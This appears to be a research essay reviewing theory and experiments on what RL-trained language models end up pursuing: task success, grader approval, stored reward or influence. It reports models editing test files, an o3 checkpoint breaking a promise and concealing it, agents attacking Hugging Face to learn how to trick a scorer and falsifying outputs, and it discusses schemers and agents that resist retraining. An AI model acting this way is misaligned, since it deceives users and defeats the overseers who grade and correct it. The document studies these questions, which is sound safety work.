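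The first two rows differ because a correction becomes part of the grader. If the developers add a test for 2100, training stops rewarding the faulty calendar and favours working code over code that passes only the old ten tests, but it equally favours code that passes all eleven. A customer's complaint that lowers the score months later has the same effect, since the agent could be aiming at code that no customer complains about. Developers can keep improving the final check, and each improvement removes some errors that would have taught the agent to satisfy the check instead of the user. With a perfect check, as with the magic box, the scores would fit both aims equally well.

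For a similar reason, training data doesn't separate the verdict from the stored number. Developers can change stored numbers, as Xiaomi's engineers do when a grading agent finds a leaked answer. If the changes follow a rule, the rule is part of what earns reward, and an agent that aims at the verdict of the whole process will take it into account. If the changes were random, they wouldn't depend on the agent's actions, so on average they would reinforce neither aim. Cohen's inferring agent, however, would learn from random changes that reward follows the stored number.

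The last row is the hardest for developers to address. Every training task is graded, so an agent that behaves well only to avoid retraining has a reason to behave well on all of them. Developers could convince it that nobody was looking and then grade it anyway. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the bad behaviour developers catch may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward and leave its goals unchanged.

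## What decides between equally rewarded targets, and whether there is only one

Two aims that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same scores, so the scores can't determine which one the agent develops. Researchers have proposed several other factors that could, including which aim was already more common when training began.

### A head start

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from the research group Geodesic, describes a model that chooses between a few ways of doing a task. Each way has an adjustable number that sets its probability. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average update to that number is the way's probability multiplied by its advantage.

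Suppose a coding model fails 70% of its attempts, succeeds in 20% because it is trying to write working code, and succeeds in 10% because it is trying to pass the tests. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.3 and every success has an advantage of 0.7. The update is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the first aim and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the second. The first aim gains more only because it produced more of the attempts, and this makes its lead larger at the next update. Under these equations, the ratio between the two aims grows from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1 by the time the model fails only 1% of its attempts.

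*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, among equally rewarded policies, those that start out more likely keep growing more likely relative to the others. The researchers also taught a small model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, although they were the same questions with a different label. So training can select a policy that the model already contains, along with that policy's behaviour outside the training inputs. The experiment doesn't compare equally rewarded policies, however, because Bob earned nothing on the A questions.

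*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence from larger training runs. It predicts how common a behaviour will become by multiplying its starting frequency by its advantage, with one constant fitted to a single run. The model's developers compared such predictions with 318 runs and found them more accurate than predictions from the starting frequency alone. However, they counted behaviours, so two aims behind the same behaviour would look like one in their data.

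Any target can benefit from a head start. If two equally rewarded aims start level, chance decides between them, because whichever drives more of the first few attempts gets ahead. But if the rewards differ, a head start only delays the effect of that difference. In one of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating succeeds on all of them. A model that rarely cheats at first learns honest work first, but enough further training still leads it to cheat. The same applies to a model that aims to write working code whenever some of its tests are faulty.

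### One aim for all tasks

As in the case for verdict-seeking, one aim for every task may be simpler than a long list of habits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that this simplicity favours influence-seekers and schemers, as well as reward-seekers, over a patchwork of narrow motives. It compares this with language models learning general patterns of language instead of memorising texts, because every text strengthens the general patterns but only one text strengthens the memory of itself.

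A patchwork of motives may still be good enough. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a separate motive for each would earn full reward. The patchwork does worse on an unfamiliar task that none of its motives fit. Training updates on such tasks should strengthen a broader motive, provided the model already has some idea of what would score well.

Even if the agent ends up with a single aim, simplicity doesn't determine which one, since "do what the user asked" is also simple. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) suggests another candidate, gaining resources or control, which helps in many environments and may be simpler to represent than many tailored policies.

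There is also evidence that good behaviour can spread from a few examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of an ordinary training mixture with tasks that reinforced beneficial traits. The resulting model beat one trained on the ordinary mixture in 44 of 53 evaluations outside that data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The model may have acquired a general aim of behaving well, but a model that had learned that graders like well-behaved answers would probably improve too.

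A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than their length. Nearly any of the many long-term goals would give a model a reason to seek reward as a means, whereas only a few goals amount to wanting reward for its own sake. This favours instrumental reward-seeking. One reader of the essay objected that such counting proves nothing until someone shows how readily a neural network learns each goal. That seems right to me about any counting argument, because a thousand unlikely goals can be less probable together than one likely goal.

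### Concepts the model already has

Training can more easily strengthen an aim whose concept the model already uses. The evidence comes mostly from simple agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

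The agents relied more on shape than on colour when choosing, although either would have identified the goal in training. They also kept some attraction to the features of their first goal after a second stage of training stopped rewarding those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of the stages could change what an agent ended up preferring.

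If language models resemble the maze agents, an aim that forms early could survive a lot of later training. Language models know far more about graders than about where scores are stored, so salience favours the grader's verdict over the stored number. It favours the intended outcome at least as much as the verdict, because companies also train models on documents that describe how they should behave. The maze agents learned from images, not text, so they are only a rough guide.

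### Reasoning that training never uses

An agent that seeks reward as a means to a further goal has to check whether reward still serves that goal, and stop seeking it if not. In training, it never has reason to stop. Redwood Research argues that the extra reasoning needed to check may therefore fade or never form, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake. This favours terminal targets over instrumental ones.

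The argument also counts against some terminal targets, because an influence-seeker's readiness to give up reward to survive would go unused in training too. Developers' tests before release might keep it in use, but they would do the same for the schemer's reasoning, as Redwood Research concedes in a footnote.

It's less clear what would make unused reasoning atrophy. If a piece of reasoning never changes an action, score-based updates wouldn't tend to weaken it. The cause would have to be something else, such as a penalty on large weights, or later learning that happens to reuse the same part of the network. A model that writes its reasoning out might lose it faster if long answers score lower. But then, as a reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out, slowness is lowering the reward, so the two aims were never equally rewarded. A preference for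 speed would also favour habits over any kind of reward-seeking, since habits don't require thinking about graders. Redwood Research offers the atrophy argument without an experiment to support it.

### What is easiest to learn

In *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, Meinke asks when training would make a model reason about its grader. He sorts attempts into two kinds and writes the average reward on a task as

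average reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about the grader, S is the average score of those attempts, and L is the average score of the rest, which rely on task-specific skills. Training can change all three.

Suppose the model thinks about the grader 1% of the time (p = 0.01), and its average reward is 0.6 when it does (S) and 0.4 when it relies on the local skill instead (L). If training follows the gradient of average reward, and p, S and L are each a sigmoid function of a separate parameter, the push towards thinking about the grader more often is p(1 − p)(S − L), or about 0.002, while the push on the local skill is (1 − p) × L(1 − L), or about 0.24. The local skill improves over a hundred times as fast, so the advantage of thinking about the grader disappears before the habit can spread.

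Now suppose there are a hundred kinds of task. If thinking about graders carries over completely from one to another, and local skills don't carry over at all, the push toward thinking about graders is a hundred times larger, about 0.2, while the push toward local skills is still 0.24. The habit of thinking about graders now has a chance of taking over. In Meinke's simulations, too, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. He hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

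He calls several of his assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at the task itself doesn't improve attempts that involve thinking about the grader. He thinks a more realistic version would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Readers pointed out that his model leaves out the effort of thinking about the grader, and that such thinking may add little to a skill the agent needs anyway. One reader also noted that arithmetic carries over between tasks very well and has nothing to do with reward.

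Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions on a language model, though Meinke describes how to do it. He also says the model has no bearing on which concept of reward a language model would learn. So ease of learning favours reward-seeking over local habits, but does not favour any particular form of reward-seeking.

### Several drives at once

The agent may not end up with a single aim. Turner expects training to produce many context-dependent drives. *The behavioral selection model* mentions a model, built by Anthropic researchers, that cared about reward hacking in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. Geodesic suggests that several drives may contribute to even a single action. In May 2026, Redwood Research described current models' misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like fitness-seeking.

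A mixed agent can sometimes still be described fairly precisely by how strongly each candidate target affects its choices. Brown and Young did this for their maze agents. They gave each object a score, and the gap between two objects' scores set the probability that an agent would reach one before the other, using the same formula that turns reward models' scores into predictions of raters' choices. They ran 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since each agent had been given only one goal object at a time.

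A researcher could treat the calendar agent in the same way. Suppose it chooses working code over a good verdict 60% of the time when the two conflict, and working code over a high stored number 88% of the time. A good verdict then scores about 0.4 lower than working code, and a high stored number about 2.0 lower. The formula predicts that the agent will choose a good verdict over a high stored number about 83% of the time. If it did so only 30% of the time, no set of scores would fit all three rates. An agent like the one built at Anthropic would need separate scores for coding and for chat.

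This is a good answer to the complaint that mixed motives make the question meaningless. But it works best when we can list the options, which was easy for coloured shapes in a maze.

### Whether "reward" names one thing

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that a model would readily adopt "reward" as a goal. He thinks it is harder to learn than a goal the model can observe during an episode. He also argues that the concept of reward doesn't apply outside training, and that its meaning within training depends on the algorithm.

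He illustrates this with agents that all want "reward" in some sense. One wants the highest possible proportion of the available reward, so it rewrites the algorithm to count a single step, gets a perfect score on that step and stops. Another wants to avoid low rewards on the particular computers that trained it, so it destroys those computers. A third wants to impress the critic, the network that predicts reward, and rewrites it to give high values. Ngo doesn't think any of these is likely. He expects models to care about reward to some extent, but thinks their more ambitious behaviour will come from goals related to the tasks themselves.

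Christiano replies that reward is central to the data that shapes these systems, and that some of them train directly to predict it. People also want to leave a legacy, which they will never observe. He thinks all of Ngo's agents would seize control of something and do harm, so the differences between them hardly matter. That may be a sufficient answer for someone worried about the danger, but it doesn't settle which target an agent would seek.

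Philosophers ask more generally what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another that always accompanied it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, which a system satisfies if it learns to produce its outputs selectively in response to its inputs. Systems that learn by imitating labelled examples do this too, but Butlin argues that only those trained by reinforcement learning are agents. Their training is sensitive to what an output leads to, so they learn to use the effects of one output on later inputs. The calendar agent, for example, reads the code first because this helps with what it does next. That is a reason to credit it with a goal, but it doesn't show which goal, because reading the code first would help whether the agent wanted a working calendar or wanted to pass the tests.

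Dretske also held, roughly, that a state is about the thing it indicates if learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. Suppose some state in the calendar agent makes it stop editing and submit. If every test suite was sound, the state indicated both that the code worked and that it would pass, so on Dretske's account it could be about either. If some suites were faulty and the state tracked whether code would pass, it indicated a pass more reliably than working code, and the account favours a pass.

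He thought it also matters whether a system can detect the same thing in several ways. If a failed test, the agent's own trial run and a user's complaint can each change the state, the best candidate for what they have in common is whether the code works. If only the tests can change it, the state is probably about the tests. Researchers could check which of these signals change the state. If neither the agent's training nor its behaviour ever separates working code from passing tests, there may be no fact about which one it wants.

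### Whether the aim survives reflection

Mallen gives two reasons to doubt that a fitness-seeker's aims would survive reflection. The first is that they fit unfamiliar situations badly, as in the earlier example of the recipe that nobody scores. For example, an agent that gained full control of its reward process would have to decide what now counted as its reward.

The second is that long-term goals have an advantage over short-term ones. Suppose a model cares mostly about reward in the present episode and very slightly about some result decades away. Only the long-term goal gives it a reason to influence what later copies want, so any notes it leaves in shared memory to shape them will tend to serve that goal. If the goal can spread this way, it may need to arise only once. Mallen's example of a stray trait spreading is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler"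 on X. In a footnote, he cautions that shaping future motives also has short-term consequences, so long-term motives aren't clearly the ones with most to gain.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that *The behavioral selection model* leaves out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen agreed that reflection might be the dominant influence. He compares AIs with people, whose motives are strongly shaped by culture as well as natural selection, though he notes that present models tend to break down over very long stretches of work. If reflection does have that much influence, even a perfect test at the end of training would identify only the aims a model has when deployment begins.

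## Experiments that try to separate the targets

We knew the aims of the calendar agents in the comparison table, so we could work out what each would do. A researcher studying a real model has to infer its aims from its choices, and most choices fit several aims. Contrastive SDF, published in July 2026, gets around part of this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether the model's choices change too. SDF stands for synthetic document finetuning, or further training on invented documents.

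### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues make two copies of one model. For each copy, a language model writes articles, memos, transcripts and manuals set in a fictional world. In the first copy's world, OpenAI's code grader scores compact list comprehensions higher than loops, while people who use coding assistants prefer loops. In the second copy's world, the grader scores loops higher and the users prefer comprehensions. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. Both copies then do the same coding tasks.

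In its simplest form, Højmark and colleagues define the measure as

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where R is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature f. Suppose the calendar task needs a list of month lengths. If the first copy uses a comprehension in 80 programs out of 100 and the second in 30, the gap is 50 points. A model that simply likes comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, for a gap of zero. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap. Both copies have read about both styles and both parties, so familiarity with comprehensions alone can't produce a gap.

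The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, because percentage-point differences understate changes near 0% and 100%. The log-odds of a rate R are ln(R / (1 − R)), so the example above gives 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2. Rises from 50% to 59% and from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but they are increases of about 0.4 and 2.4 in log-odds. The second is much harder to produce, since only a tenth of the programs were left to change.

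They used three features: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the code stop. These are matters of style, so a model that only wants working code has no reason of its own to switch. They set the grader against the users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law, and expected the law to matter least.

### Testing the method on known aims

To check that the gap reflects whom a model is trying to please, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party (the grader, the users or the leadership). For each version, they put the model in a workspace where the three parties wanted different things, told it to act for one of them and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the model's reasoning so that pleasing this party looked like its own aim, and trained a copy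 of the model on the edited attempts. When they asked each version directly whom it served, it named the right party on 82–99% of questions.

On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. For comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points against the users. On three other sets of coding tasks, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions again favoured the party they had learned to please, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on all three.

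Højmark and colleagues think the problem lies in the user-pleasing version rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training moved it towards the users on every set of tasks, but not far enough. Their explanation is plausible, but it means we shouldn't read much into whether a single gap is slightly above or below zero. Changes between versions of the same model are more reliable, because any accidental bias in the documents affects both versions.

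The researchers also say that they had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the results became reliable, so they may have adjusted the method until it gave the answers they already knew. Two models that they hadn't trained provide a better check. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to teach gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, however it did so. Both models learned to edit the test files.

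For list comprehensions, the grader gap averaged over the three opposing parties was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more deeply than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and learning only that trick would not be expected to change how a model builds lists, so the result suggests that training on one kind of cheating made the models more inclined to do what graders want in general.

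### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairings of the four parties, the three features and the two directions. They tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average gap rose over training in all three pairings that included the grader. It stayed flat or changed less when users, leadership and EU law were paired with one another. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, the gaps should have grown in those pairings too. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller on two other sets of tasks, including one of longer programming exercises, and the evidence there was mixed.

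It's still possible that later checkpoints mainly became better at remembering documents about graders. In one published transcript, a late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks and uses them, but never mentions that OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. That model wasn't choosing between the two parties, because it recalled only the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested several alternative explanations, including longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that none accounts for the rise. I think a tendency to think of the grader first may be part of seeking a grader's approval, but finding that tendency is weaker than finding that a model considered both parties and chose the grader over the developer.

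### Breaking a promise

Because quotation marks are a trivial matter, the researchers also instilled beliefs about honesty. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reverse this. Each copy then gets a coding task that it can finish only with a restricted tool. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

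| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing about doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the late checkpoint by nearly 70. In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

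Before the document training, the late checkpoint broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. Reading that graders reward finishing barely changed its behaviour, which would make sense if it already expected this. Reading that graders reward honesty changed its behaviour a lot. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets made honesty more prominent.

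In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model remembers that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and considers admitting that it can't finish. It then reasons that admitting this will make the unit tests fail, so the grader will mark the attempt as a failure. It makes the promise, breaks it and doesn't tell the user. Unlike in the quotation-mark transcript, the model considers both the leadership and the grader.

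These results come from one training run of one model family, using checkpoints that OpenAI never released, and each rate comes from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier recipe, the final rates differed by only four points. This probably understates the variation, because the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

### Aims that produce the same gap

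A large grader gap shows that a model follows the grader over its users or its developer. Measuring this gap is more informative than counting cheats because it distinguishes a reward-seeker from a model with a fixed set of tricks. A large gap is also evidence against the explanation that the model is trying to help users and thinks they want whatever scores well, since the documents state that users want the opposite.

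But five of the seven calendar agents would have the same gap. If the grader prefers single quotation marks, using them leads to a better verdict, a higher stored number, a higher return on the action, more reward for other copies, and a better chance that the model's tendencies survive. The agents that want human approval or a working calendar would do what the users prefer, if anything. So Contrastive SDF separates the grader from users and developers, but it doesn't separate the verdict from the number, or a model that wants good scores for their own sake from one that wants to avoid retraining.

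Different documents might let the method also separate the grader's verdict from the stored score. Suppose one copy of the model reads that the grader prefers single quotation marks, but that a fault in the training software records a higher score for double ones. It should use single marks if it wants a favorable verdict and double if it wants a high stored score. Models may know too little about how companies store scores for this to work.

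Contrastive SDF also depends on models believing invented documents. In the forum discussion of the work, a co-author said he somewhat expected this to stop working on more capable models, because they would notice that the documents contradict everything else they know. He also thought developers could already train current models to detect false facts. Because models don't always recall implanted beliefs during complicated tasks, a gap of zero on a new model might mean only that the documents had failed.

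### Offering the agent its reward

In the honest test that Redwood Research proposes, developers instead truthfully offer the model control of its own reward. This could separate aims that Contrastive SDF can't, since an agent that wants a high stored number should accept, while an influence-seeker or a verdict-seeker should refuse. Accepting is much more informative than refusing, because a schemer or a model that just wants to do its job would refuse too.

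A reward-seeker that doesn't trust the developers would too. Redwood Research suggests that developers could earn a reputation for honesty or train models to believe them, but doubts that either would work reliably.

Contrastive SDF may make it harder to get models to believe offers from developers. It works by filling a model's training data with false statements about what its developers and graders want, and later models may well read about the practice. A model that knows developers do this has some reason to doubt an offer that sounds too good, so a company that uses both contrastive SDF and offers might have to choose which one to protect.

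Training on the test would make it useless. If developers penalise every model that takes the reward, the models will learn to refuse, but they might do so because they have stopped wanting the number or because they have stopped believing the offers, and their scores would be the same either way. Redwood Research expects that training too close to the test could teach a reward-seeker to believe that honest tests are dishonest, or could produce an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect.

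An offer doesn't have to end in the model's retirement. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended aims, including reward-seeking, may take few resources to satisfy, and that satisfying them would make models more willing to reveal them. It also imagines a deal in which a modest influence-seeker admits its aim in exchange for harmless work such as reviewing code. Agents that would refuse the original test might accept such a deal. But a model could falsely claim such an aim just to get what is offered, so these admissions would need some independent check.

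### A result that would prove Turner wrong

To refute Turner's prediction about reward optimisers, a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication would have to describe a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
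- It acquired this preference through standard training. Telling it to maximise reward, or training it on examples of doing so, doesn't count.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

His second prediction has a stricter test, which also requires evidence that the model isn't just acting out what it has read about AIs. One way to get that evidence would be to repeat the result with a model whose training text didn't mention AI.

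The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, but this doesn't satisfy the first condition, because breaking the promise was how it completed the task. The transcript in which o3 returned 4 to a user who wanted an odd number comes closer, because the model gave up the task to do what it believed the grader would reward. But this is a single transcript that the researchers selected, and the model didn't try to change how the reward worked.

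Redwood's cheating models edited test files, which interferes with the grader. But Højmark and colleagues tested them again after the document training, on tasks that no honest program could pass because one test contradicted another. The gpt-oss-120b version edited the test file in 2% of attempts, no more often than the original model, and the Kimi K2.5 version did so in 13%. The gpt-oss-120b version more often wrote a special case into its program to satisfy the contradictory test, which Turner would count as gaming the specification.

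These conditions are useful because they are definite, but they cover only some of the targets. An agent that wanted the grader's verdict, earned it honestly and never interfered with anything could not meet the third condition, however little it cared about the task. Turner's prediction could therefore hold even if such agents were common. But an agent that tampered with its reward only to avoid retraining would meet the conditions, although Turner's original claim was that agents won't value reward intrinsically.

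### What OpenAI's agents wanted in July

Strong evidence about motives can also come from an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

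The agents' beliefs explain this preference. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so a correct answer was no use to them unless they knew what the scorer would accept. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which has the same title as the full report, adds that the reason agents gave most often was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared computers and accounts.

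This is hard to explain if the agents only wanted to solve the tasks, since understanding a scorer doesn't solve them. It fits agents that wanted to pass, whether they thought of passing as a verdict or as a recorded result. Their willingness to tamper with the scorer counts against the narrower aim of producing work that would pass the existing scorer without tampering.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that wants reward only for its own episode shouldn't do. These agents may have wanted success for every copy. However, agents that had impossible tasks or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway had little to lose, so even a weak wish to help the others could have been enough.

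Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and describe these systems as often unreliable. They studied only agents that had joined the shared discussion, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, so the finding is weak evidence of how common this motive is in other models, or in agents whose tasks were possible.

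### Limits of stated reasoning

Much of what we know about the July agents comes from what they wrote while working, and the explanation of the o3 checkpoint's broken promise comes from the same kind of evidence. Such writing shows that a model has an idea of its grader, but it is consistent with several aims. An agent that writes that it has to understand the scorer may want to pass, to get a high score, to be part of the next release, or only to finish its task.

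A model's reasoning can also mislead readers about what it will do. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise seemed, for several sentences, to be reasoning toward honesty, and a reader who stopped there would have predicted that it would keep the promise. Højmark and colleagues note that a model's reasoning often doesn't map cleanly onto its final action, which is why they compare actions. They also say that their published transcripts are cherry-picked, so the transcripts illustrate a pattern but don't measure how common it is.

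A model that expects someone to read its reasoning might write for that reader. The July agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, yet many wrote openly about cheating. This suggests that they weren't writing for the scorer, unless they assumed it would look only at their actions. The agents also looked for ways to alter their own records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified output, though what the investigators found was small and easy to notice.

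Measurements inside the network avoid some of these problems but have others. Passages from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted in the comments on Højmark and colleagues' forum post, describe grader awareness that the model never put into words. This awareness usually seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, though in some cases the model appeared to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. Suppressing it mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour. Making the training tasks look more like real use substantially changed some of those habits but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so grader awareness can't be their only cause.
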